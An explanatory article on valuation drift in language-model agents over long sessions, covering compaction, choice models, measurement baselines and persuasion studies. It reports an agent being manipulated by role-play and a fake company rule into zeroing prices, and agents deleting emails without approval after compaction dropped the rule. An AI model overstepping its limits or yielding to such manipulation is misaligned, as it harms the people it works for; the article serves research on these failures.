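# How language models' valuations shift over long interactions

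## How a conversation's history enters a model's choices

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and businesses now use such models as agents that order stock, answer customers and negotiate prices. This work depends on the model's *valuations*, which are how much it favours one option over another, as shown by its statements, choices, prices or bets. The term implies nothing about feelings. Valuations can change during a long interaction. For example, a purchasing agent might have orders to pay at most $100 for a machine part. This limit is its *reservation price*, the worst price at which it should still accept a deal. The supplier opens at $120 and the agent refuses. Forty messages later, after much friendly talk about delivery dates and past orders, the supplier offers the same part at $120 again, and the agent accepts. The model and the market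 are also the same as before, so the only difference is the forty messages between the two offers.

In late 2025, a Claude agent named Claudius ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a startup called Andon Labs had put it in charge of stock and prices and told it to make a profit. According to the journalist Joanna Stern, in an account carried by To Vima, the agent followed its rules at first. Then one reporter spent hours, and more than 140 messages, persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all. A colleague cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and every price dropped to zero.

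Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested afterwards that the agent may have lost track of its goals because so much history had accumulated. In *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the wider experiment, Anthropic attributes many of the agents' problems to their training to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The two explanations could both be true, but they make different predictions. An agent that is simply too nice should fall for a good forgery as readily in the first message as in the 140th. The newsroom episode can't be used to separate the explanations, because the pressure and the ploys built up along with the history.

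### What the model reads at each turn

A model's *context* is all the text it takes into account when it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and tool results. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used in training. Developers measure the context's size in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and Anthropic's recent models can hold a million of them.

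A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a conversation, so the model doesn't remember earlier messages as a person would. Instead, the software around the model sends the whole conversation again with every new message, which Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls "stateless". At turn 40, the model processes turns 1 to 39, including its own replies, along with the new message. Its answer then becomes part of the input for turn 41. A newer feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the transcript for a few minutes so that the developer doesn't need to resend it, but this only changes who stores the text.

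A developer can insert replies into a transcript that the model never wrote, and the model will continue from them as it would from its own. The history a model receives also depends on which model it is. Many models generate reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's interface drops that reasoning from later turns on its older models and keeps it by default on most of its newer ones, so a newer agent at turn 40 may still have in its context both a concession it made at turn 12 and its reasons for making it.

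A *session* is one continuous interaction in which the software carries the *history* forward. The history is the part of the context that has built up since the session began. A *fresh copy* is the same model with no history. If the purchasing agent and a fresh copy of it receive the same instructions and the same $120 offer, any reliable difference between their answers must come from the history.

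### When the history outgrows its space

Long sessions eventually fill the model's context window. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary that replaces part of the history so that the session can continue. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, the default trigger is 150,000 tokens, and the standard prompt is to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It contains no separate request for limits or prohibitions. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the summary also has to be ready before the next message arrives, so it may omit a detail which that message makes important. Each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so it cannot recover what that summary left out and may lose more.

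The information lost in compaction is often a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, given only a neutral prompt to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and the summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13. Some unauthorized deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task, as in one session where the task changed from suggesting deletions to making them.

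Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found the same erosion in stronger models. Their programming task came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet for the two models with million-token windows, task scores hardly changed when the researchers forced compaction to happen earlier and more often, so the scores alone would not have revealed the loss.

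A price ceiling is the same sort of instruction, since it restricts how the agent may do its job and may exist nowhere except in the conversation. Neither team tested one. But if the buyer typed "no more than $100" in an early message, a compaction could remove it, and an agent that then pays $120 hasn't yielded to anybody's charm. It no longer has the number. (A limit in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, should be safer, because the software that Salle and colleagues used puts the system prompt back alongside each summary.)

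### From scores to choices

Suppose the history is intact. How does it change the answer? For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, called a *logit*, from the whole context. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the context, $u_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The *temperature* $\tau$ is a setting outside the network. As *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) explains, a temperature of 0 always picks the token with the highest logit, a temperature of 1 samples tokens in proportion to their softmax probabilities, and higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly across tokens.

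As an invented example, suppose the purchasing agent can answer only "accept" or "refuse". At the start, the logit for "refuse" is 2 higher than the logit for "accept", so at temperature 1 the agent accepts with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, about 12%. If the forty messages shift the difference by 3, the logit for "accept" is now 1 higher, and the probability of acceptance rises to about 73%. The same shift raises the probability from 2% to 88% at temperature 0.5, and from 0% to 100% at temperature 0.

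Only the gap between the two scores affects the choice, so a history that raised both equally would have no effect. At temperature 0, a history that shrank the lead of "refuse" from 2 to 0.1 would not change the agent's choices either, although one more friendly remark might then be enough to change them.

Researchers like to look directly at a model's token probabilities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) labels its two options 1 and 2, so the first token of the answer contains the whole choice, and its probability measures how strongly the model leans toward that option. With human subjects, researchers have to estimate this from repeated trials. In a real negotiation, an agent writes whole paragraphs before reaching a deal, and each token it samples joins the context used to compute the next token's probabilities.

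Economists will recognise the formula. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that it has exactly the form of a *random utility model*, in which a chooser gives each option a systematic value plus a random shock and takes the option with the highest total:

$$U_i = u_i(x) + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. The proof is short. Hold $\varepsilon_i$ fixed. Option $i$ beats option $j$ whenever $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + (u_i - u_j)/\tau$. Multiply the probabilities of these events over all the rivals, average over $\varepsilon_i$, and substitute $t = e^{-\varepsilon_i}$. What remains is

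$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j \exp\!\left(\frac{u_j - u_i}{\tau}\right)$$

and $1/K$ is the softmax probability of option $i$. In studies of people the systematic value is hidden, and economists infer it from choices. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, a researcher can read it off directly.

The equivalence holds for any scores, so it is not evidence that a model has stable preferences. The term $u_i(x)$ depends on the entire context $x$, and the mathematics doesn't limit how much it can change when $x$ does. Within one context, the scores put the options in a consistent order because they are numbers. But every message in a session creates a new context, and only experiments can show whether the order stays the same.

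### A measurement on fresh copies

Most experiments so far have compared contexts that differ by a few words. They are *one-shot measurements*, which estimate a model's valuations from single questions, each put to a fresh copy of the model. For example, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a choice model of the same family to a language model's answers and derives the language model's willingness to pay for particular features.

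Buchanan and Foster's own experiment is a careful example. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and required a one-letter answer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven open-weight models, and none of them reasoned before answering in the main runs. Every question went to an isolated session. The researchers then fitted the value function

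$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive $\beta$ means *risk aversion*: the model gives up some expected return in exchange for less uncertainty.

All twelve models came out risk averse, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The fitted function favours a portfolio that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35% over one that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.0056, so Qwen should choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. The method looks sound, because when Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a $\beta$ of 0.0045, they recovered an estimate of 0.0046 on menus that were not in the training.

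No model preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and more risk. The models' choices were also nearly always *transitive*, meaning that a model which chose A over B and B over C also chose A over C. Eleven of the twelve models passed this test in at least 95.7% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku passed in 85.7%. Transitivity matters commercially because an agent with circular preferences can be exploited through a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together leave it with a sure loss. For example, it might pay a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, ending up with its original portfolio and three dollars less.

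How strongly the models preferred one option was much less steady. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both of the others and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed put. On their index, where 1 means no change, scores ran from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. (In a single comparison, 0.122 would mean that an option nobody should want had shifted the odds by a factor of about 15.)

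An option's position also affected the models' choices. The researchers swapped the labels A and B and counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position again instead of the same portfolio. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of pairs where one portfolio had a higher return and the other had lower risk, and in 42% of pairs where both had equal value under the fitted function.

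So irrelevant details affect a choice most when the options are close in value. This is a problem in bargaining, because a reservation price is by definition the point where taking the deal and walking away are worth about the same.

The estimates also changed with the prompt's wording. The table gives $\beta$ for the seven open-weight models under the original prompt and two rewordings, and for four of those models under a version that asked for written reasoning before the choice.

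| Model | Original prompt | Compact table | Neutral sentences | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | – |
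| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B barely respond to the rewording, but Llama 3.1 8B goes from one of the most risk-averse models in the study to almost indifferent to risk, a sixtyfold change, when the same numbers are presented in a terser layout. Its estimate is probably fragile because its scores respond only weakly to returns and risks. Still, the most and least cautious of the twelve models differed by less than fourfold, so for some models, rewording the question can change the result more than switching to another model.

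The last column is the most relevant to long sessions because when a model writes out its reasoning first, its choice follows several sentences of its own text, which serve as a short history. Writing the reasoning first lowered the estimates for Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B by more than two fifths and raised those for the other two models by about a quarter.

Buchanan and Foster asked each question in isolation so that earlier ones couldn't affect the answer, which is the right design for finding out what a model does by default. They leave open whether that default holds up under longer reasoning or fuller instructions. By message forty, a purchasing agent has thousands of tokens in its context, many of them from a supplier with an interest in what it chooses. Its choices may differ from a fresh copy's by chance, because it has learned something relevant, or because its valuations have shifted,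 and telling these apart takes some care. But anyone who tests an agent before sending it out to bargain is assuming that valuations measured on fresh copies still describe the agent mid-session.

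## What counts as drift in a valuation, and how it is measured

In the invented example above, forty messages of history raised the purchasing agent's chance of accepting the supplier's offer from about 12% to about 73%. Write $x$ for the offer, $A$ for accepting it and $h$ for the history. The whole effect of the history is

$$\text{total shift} = P(A \mid x, h) - P(A \mid x, \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no history. Here it comes to 61 percentage points. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a shift in a model's beliefs in the same way, by comparing the distribution of its answers with and without the accumulated text.

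Some of the shift may be reasonable. Suppose the history includes the news that the supplier delivered its last five orders on time, and a fresh copy that reads this in one plain sentence accepts 30% of the time. Reliable delivery is worth paying for, so 18 of the 61 points come from learning something. *Valuation drift* is the rest:

$$\text{drift} = P(A \mid x, h) - P(A \mid x, f)$$

where $f$ is a short, neutral statement of the relevant facts and instructions that the agent's context still contains. In the example, drift is 43 points. The change also has to be systematic: it should turn up again, in the same direction, when researchers run other conversations of the same kind.

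Whoever writes $f$ has to judge which facts bear on the price. The formula also treats the fresh copy's response to those facts as the justified one, although a fresh copy can overreact too.

The fresh copy's answers are a convenient reference point, but they are no more the model's true valuation than its answers in other contexts. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two countries on questions such as which has better vibes. The models did this either with no further context or while writing, for example, a news article or a Reddit post. With no context, all five leaned further towards Global North countries than they did on average across the settings. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task shifted the choices significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the temperature.

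### Chance and the retest baseline

Researchers often see only a model's answers and have to estimate the probabilities behind them. One simple measure is the flip rate, which is how often the answer changes when the model is asked once before the session and once late in it. The flip rate can be high without drift, because answers can also change by chance. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time and B otherwise, whatever has gone before. Two independent answers differ with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so the flip rate is 42% even though the model's probabilities stay the same.

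A flip rate therefore needs a *retest baseline*, the rate at which answers change when researchers merely ask again. Even then it is a crude measure. If the model picks A with probability $p$ at first and $q$ later, the flip rate exceeds the baseline by

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

If the share of A answers starts at $p = 0.7$, a fall to 0.5 raises the flip rate from 42% to only 50%, and an equally large rise to 0.9 lowers it to 34%. If the share starts at 0.5, the flip rate stays at 50% however far the model drifts. The difference between the two shares, $q - p$, does not have these problems.

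The baseline can be large. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, put 198 difficult science questions to GPT-4o three times each in isolated, identical calls, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When they showed the model a fixed earlier answer, 8.8% of answers changed if they told it to answer again and 16.7% if they told it to reconsider. Because the rate varies with the instruction, the control has to use the same wording as the test.

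The main experiment used general-knowledge questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. After each copy saw the others' answers, 46.9% of answers changed, but this overstates peer influence because 37.0% changed when the copies reconsidered alone. In only 39% of the changes after exposure had a copy switched to a peer's answer after keeping its original answer when it reconsidered alone.

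Those copies ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, but the servers' arithmetic can still differ slightly from run to run. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that sending the same requests in a different order switched about 6% of answers between correct and incorrect on a set of competition mathematics problems, and under 0.5% on a multiple-choice test. The variation vanished with routines whose arithmetic doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that a provider that stores replies may return an old one when it receives an identical question, which makes a model look steadier than it is.

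The options also have to stay in the same order, since their position can affect which one a model chooses. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option. At some time horizons, several of the models changed their choice more than half the time when the two options swapped places.

The 42% figure is calculated as if the answers were independent, but they aren't when a model can see its first answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, handle this with a matched control. They replay a question, the model's answer and one line of user pushback, then replay the same text without the pushback. On moral questions, the models in the control kept their answers far more often than they would have if each answer were drawn independently, so the right baseline here is lower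 than the formula gives.

Whole sessions also need to be repeated. In *FIGS* (2026), researchers ran 200 multi-turn scenarios three times with each of three assistants. Overall failure rates barely changed between repeats, but only 2% of pairs of conversations matched. In the scenarios that tested for flattery and caving in, 38% of pairs differed in what the assistant ended up doing, such as holding its position in one run and abandoning it in the other. A single collapse, like that of the newsroom vending machine, is therefore only one of the outcomes that repeated runs might produce.

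Detecting a small shift takes many answers. With 100 answers from the fresh copy and 100 from the agent in mid-session, at shares near 70%, chance alone produces differences of up to about 13 points in 95% of experiments. With 1,000 answers each, the margin is about 4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from a second kind that comes from the choice of questions, which repeated answers can't reduce. Asking the fresh copy and the agent the same questions reduces the effect of this second kind on the comparison. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing results by question and averaging over repeated answers together cut the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

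A finding of "no drift" needs the same care. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied changes caused by further training rather than by interaction history, but the same precautions apply: comparing two samples of the unchanged model to check that the measured difference is zero, and stating how large a change the test could have missed. The model's settings can also hide a shift. A model trained on harmful advice answered almost normally when it reasoned before replying, but shifted clearly when Kaplan turned the reasoning off.

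### Why close choices move most

The same change in a model's scores can affect its choices a lot or only a little. At temperature 1, a model whose score for A is 0.4 higher than its score for B picks A 60% of the time. If the interaction history lowers that gap by 1, the share falls to 35%. If the gap starts at 3, the same reduction lowers the share only from 95% to 88%.

A small change in the gap changes the probability by roughly $p(1-p)/\tau$ times as much, and $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. Drift therefore affects choices most when the model is near indifference, as an agent is near its reservation price. To compare changes in the gap itself, a researcher can estimate the gap as $\tau \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, using the observed share of A choices as $p$. This fails if the model picked A in all 100 draws, because the estimate is then infinite.

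Huang and Zhang gave each model 240 short moral cases 21 times each and used the split in its answers to estimate how close it was to indifference on each case. When the user then expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, answers moved by about 40 points more on the closely divided cases than on those where all 21 answers had agreed. The opinion also had some effect on the settled cases, which were so numerous that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. A test made up of easy questions would still understate the effect on an agent facing one close decision, so a test of a purchasing agent should include plenty of prices near its limit.

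### Learning, forgetting and reporting

Suppose the purchasing agent would pay up to $100 for a part and then learns that one unit in ten leaks. If its limit drops to $60, and a fresh copy that reads the same fact also stops at $60, the change is due to the new information and isn't drift. If the agent's limit instead drops to $40, perhaps after a bad-tempered exchange about the leaks, while the fresh copy still stops at $60, the extra $20 is drift.

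If a rival supplier invented the fault, the drop to $60 comes from deception rather than drift, because a fresh copy of the model that reads the same claim also drops to $60. The buyer may lose just as much money, but the remedy is to check claims, and shortening the session wouldn't help.

In long documents, it is harder to separate the effect of facts from the effect of everything else. Geng and colleagues had models read political books, then blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. The models' answers still shifted, and the shifts were not consistently smaller, which suggests that the general slant of the text mattered more than particular facts. But the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which can miss passages that bear on a question without resembling it. A shift can also reflect a model's assumptions about whom it is working for.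 Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a new writing task changed a model's preferences or its estimate of what the user wanted. This distinction matters because a purchasing agent that pays more when its employer's production line has stopped may be responding correctly to the employer's needs rather than drifting.

Forgetting is a separate failure. If compaction has deleted the $100 limit from the agent's context, the neutral statement given to the fresh copy must omit it too. Both then accept $120, and the formula gives zero drift. Forgetting is harder to identify when the limit is still in the text but no longer affects the agent's choices. A researcher can ask a copy of the agent what its limit is. If the copy answers "$100" and the agent still pays $120, the number was available. Restating the rule is a weaker test. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that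 even an inserted exchange about unit conversions partly restored a model's original manner. An agent that recovers after a reminder therefore had not necessarily forgotten anything.

Their study also includes a change that may be only in reporting. Asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, a model said it had no preferences. After a long coding session, it named Python. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a fresh chat the model declines to answer 95% of the time and names Python in 80% of the remaining cases, or 4% of all replies. After the session, it declines only 10% of the time and still names Python in 80% of the rest, or 72% of all replies. Python's share of all replies has risen by 68 points, but its standing against the other languages hasn't changed.

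To find out whether the ranking changed, researchers can compare only the replies that name a language, or give the model a programming task and see which language it uses. They can also require an answer, but that format can introduce its own bias. Huang and Zhang found that pushback made models more inclined to say "no" to yes/no questions, whichever way the question was framed. A change in reporting alone could still matter commercially, because a buyer that begins to volunteer its preferences gives the seller useful information.

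### Experimental designs

The simplest design asks the same question before and after a session. Geng and colleagues did this with models that debated, read or did research in between, and found that answers changed under these realistic conditions. But their protocol has no stage where the model answers again without such activity in between, so the percentage of changed answers includes an unknown share of changes that happened by chance. Also, if the first answer stays in the context, the model may repeat it to stay consistent. Putting the first question to a separate, fresh copy of the model avoids this.

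*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) added the missing control in a study of stated confidence. One group of questions received four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail, within a single conversation. Another group was asked five times, each time in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 points over the single conversation and by 0.4 across the new ones, while the other two models showed no significant change. This is thin evidence, with only 15 questions per model. In the published method, the confidence question also appears only once per conversation, which is hard to reconcile with a score that compares two turns.

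A cleaner method is *snapshot-then-probe*. Researchers make an exact copy of the model's context at some point in the session, put a question to the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. The question never enters the original session, so they can test it at many points without earlier tests affecting later ones.

Ding and colleagues gave each question to two versions of the model. One had the real session as its context and the other had meaningless filler text with the same length and the same pattern of turns. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. With $n$ questions, the drift gap at point $t$ is

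$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\bar{J}_{t,i}^{\,\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_{t,i}^{\,\text{session}}\right]$$

where $\bar{J}_{t,i}$ is the average score for question $i$. If replies average 2.4 after filler and 1.7 after the real session, the gap is 0.7, and a positive gap means drift away from the assistant's manner.

Comparing the real text with equally long filler rules out length as the cause, but it doesn't show which part of the real text was responsible. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled or unrelated coding sessions had comparable effects. In their comparison of 23 models, every model read a session produced by a Claude model, so for most of them the "history" came from a different model.

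Measuring valuations would mean replacing the score with the probability of choosing A and adding a third copy. The purchasing agent's offer would go to one copy with the real history, one with the neutral statement of facts and instructions, padded with filler to match the history's length, and one with filler alone. Drift is the difference in probability between the first copy and the second. The difference between the second and the third is the effect of the facts and instructions. Each copy would have to answer many times, over several sessions.

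### Does drift level off?

Another approach measures how far a model is from a reference model at each turn. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence between a model's choices and the reference's is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, but it doesn't show which way the model has moved. If the reference accepts an offer 60% of the time, a model that accepts 35% of the time and a model that accepts 83% of the time are both about 0.13 nats away. The direction matters a great deal to a counterparty hoping to profit from the model.

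Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used this distance to challenge the common view that models wander further off course the longer a conversation runs. They write the distance at turn $t$ as $D_t$ and model its movement as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is a systematic pull, $\eta_t$ is noise of at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder of the goal. If the pull points back towards some level $D^*$, drift stays bounded. Take the simplest case, in which the pull removes a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the excess at every turn. Without reminders,

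$$|D_t - D^*| \le (1-\kappa)^t\,|D_0 - D^*| + \frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}$$

so the starting point fades and only a band of noise remains. A reminder of strength $\delta$ at every turn lowers the resting level by $\delta/\kappa$. A single reminder wears off, with a fraction $(1-\kappa)^k$ of its effect left after $k$ turns. (The published bound instead subtracts the average strength of the reminders from $\epsilon$. With strong reminders its right-hand side eventually turns negative, which no distance can be.)

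Two experiments tested the idea, with GPT-4.1 as the reference. In the first, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, a formal tone, 100 to 200 words) while the user pressed for a chattier style and a personal anecdote. The average distance from the reference levelled off at about 15.0 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. In the second, which used the benchmark τ-bench, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as booking a flight, talking to a service agent. Reminders came at turns 4 and 7. Another model graded how well each customer kept to its role and goal on a scale from 1 to 5.

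| Simulated customer | Distance, no reminders | Distance, reminders | Grade, no reminders | Grade, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Two short reminders reduced the distance by 6% to 12% and raised the grades by about half a point or more.

The evidence for a pull towards equilibrium is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and took a negative slope $b$ as the sign of a restoring force, with the resting level at $-a/b$. But the slope would also be negative, at $-1$, if each turn's distance were an independent draw around a fixed average, because a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B was $-1.05$ without reminders and $-1.01$ with them. The fitted resting level for that model also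 rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The data do support the claim that the distance didn't build up over these conversations, which were much shorter than the newsroom's 140 messages.

They also measured departure from an assigned goal, but a valuation can drift without any measurable departure from that goal. Much of the distance between Llama and GPT-4.1 exists because they are different models. More importantly, the reference was given the same conversation as the model under test. If forty friendly messages made both more likely to pay $120, the distance between them could stay the same while the buyer overpaid. A test for valuation drift would need a reference that hasn't been given those messages, most obviously a fresh copy of the buyer.

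## Shifts caused by persuasion and by reading

Geng and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after it either argued with another model or spent a long time reading or doing web research.

### Debate and persuasion

For the arguments, the researchers wanted questions that models disagree on. They picked 30 borderline safety requests that one model would answer and another would refuse, and had language models write 30 moral dilemmas based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. In one dilemma, city officials must decide whether street artists may perform with loudspeakers before the loudspeaker permit arrives. The researchers ran each pair of models through the questions three times.

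In the debates, two models from different developers took opposite sides for ten rounds and could argue however they liked. In the persuasion runs, one model tried to change the other's mind using only one technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy, or the support of admired people. The researchers recorded the position the model stated afterwards and what it did in a practical task that raised the same issue. GPT-5-mini judged which side each action favoured. The table gives the percentage of stated positions and of actions that changed.

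| Model | Debate, stated position | Debate, action | Facts, stated position | Facts, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 |

The models' stated positions were a poor guide to their actions. Claude Sonnet 4 changed far fewer stated positions than GPT-5 but about as many actions. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two rounds to ten for these two models, most of the change in stated positions came early, while actions kept changing with more rounds, so a two-round test of stated positions alone would have missed much of the effect.

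A model's figure also depends on its opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety requests, and Geng and colleagues think this helped it convince the other model that a request was harmful. GPT-5 may therefore have become more cautious in some of the cases where it changed.

### Reading and research

In the reading experiments, nobody tried to persuade the model of anything. Between two rounds of questions, it read and summarised one of 14 works, cut off at 80,000 words. Half the works were conservative and half progressive, and they ranged from Machiavelli's *The Prince* to a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. The 51 questions were political, on subjects such as gun control and rent control.

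Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4%, and the other four models changed between 6.7% and 13.5%. When the models instead researched the same works on the web, the figures fell to between 1.7% for GPT-5 and 10.8% for Grok 4. This is probably because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries, which left much less of each author's prose in the context.

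The results differ greatly between the two kinds of text, which these averages do not show. Geng and colleagues also asked models to rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A positive number in the last two columns below means movement away from the model's starting position. Each figure is an average over seven works.

| Model | Answers changed, conservative works (%) | Answers changed, progressive works (%) | Points moved, conservative works | Points moved, progressive works |
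|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 34.2 | 20.2 | 37.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5 | 9.3 | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 15.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | −0.5 |

(GPT-5's results for individual works average 10.4%, although the paper's headline figure for it is 13.5%.)

The models leaned progressive to begin with, so conservative books could shift their answers further. More answers changed as the conservative reading grew from 5,000 tokens to 80,000, while progressive works usually caused a shift early or not at all.

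### How much of the change is chance

Geng and colleagues had no retest baseline, and their appendices contain no substitute for one. One of their significance tests checks whether the share of changed answers is above zero, but any randomness in the answers would put it above zero. Another shows only that some models changed their answers more often than others. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by first author Jiayi Geng, cites p-values below 0.05 as a sign that the shifts are systematic, but these two tests can't establish that.

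Chance alone cannot explain the largest figures, because the probability that two independent answers differ, $2p(1-p)$, never exceeds 50%. GPT-5's 72.7% is well above that. Its 54.7% after debate is only slightly above, but GPT-5 would reach 50% by chance only if it answered every question by coin toss. The figures of about 25% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B are much harder to interpret, because they are close to the 22.4% that Hao and colleagues found when they merely asked GPT-4o again.

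The results for progressive works offer a rough substitute for the missing baseline. After reading them, Grok 4 changed a fifth of its answers, but its average agreement hardly moved. If a fifth would have changed on any retest, the conservative works account for only about 14 of the 34 percentage points of changed answers. The progressive works may still have had real effects that cancelled out in the average, since a progressive book might reverse some of Grok 4's conservative answers while strengthening its progressive ones. The 37-point shift in average agreement after conservative works is hard to attribute to chance, because the average hardly moved after progressive ones.

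Actions look noisier. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its actions whichever work it read, as one would expect if most of those changes had nothing to do with what it read. Grok 4, by contrast, changed 15% of its actions after reading John Rawls and 70% after reading Michael Oakeshott.

A later experiment found that small models often change their views even without a persuasive tactic. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked models for their view on a controversial claim, argued against that view, and asked again after eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 nano changed its view and kept the new one in 63% to 69% of trials, depending on the tactic, and in 52% of trials in a baseline condition with no persuasive tactic. The tactics therefore added at most 18 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline was 87%, higher than with any of the tactics.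 Larger models probably change their views less often.

### When changing an answer is reasonable

A model that never changed its position in ten rounds of argument would be rigid, which is also a fault. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how models' opinions change over many sessions, gives a low revision score to a model that resists every change, including changes that new evidence justifies.

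This point applies most strongly to the debates. The researchers chose the questions because models disagreed about them, and a model that changed its answer in response to a better argument was doing what a good adviser does. Geng and colleagues didn't show a fresh copy of the model the same arguments, plainly stated, so their figures can't distinguish persuasion by better arguments from drift.

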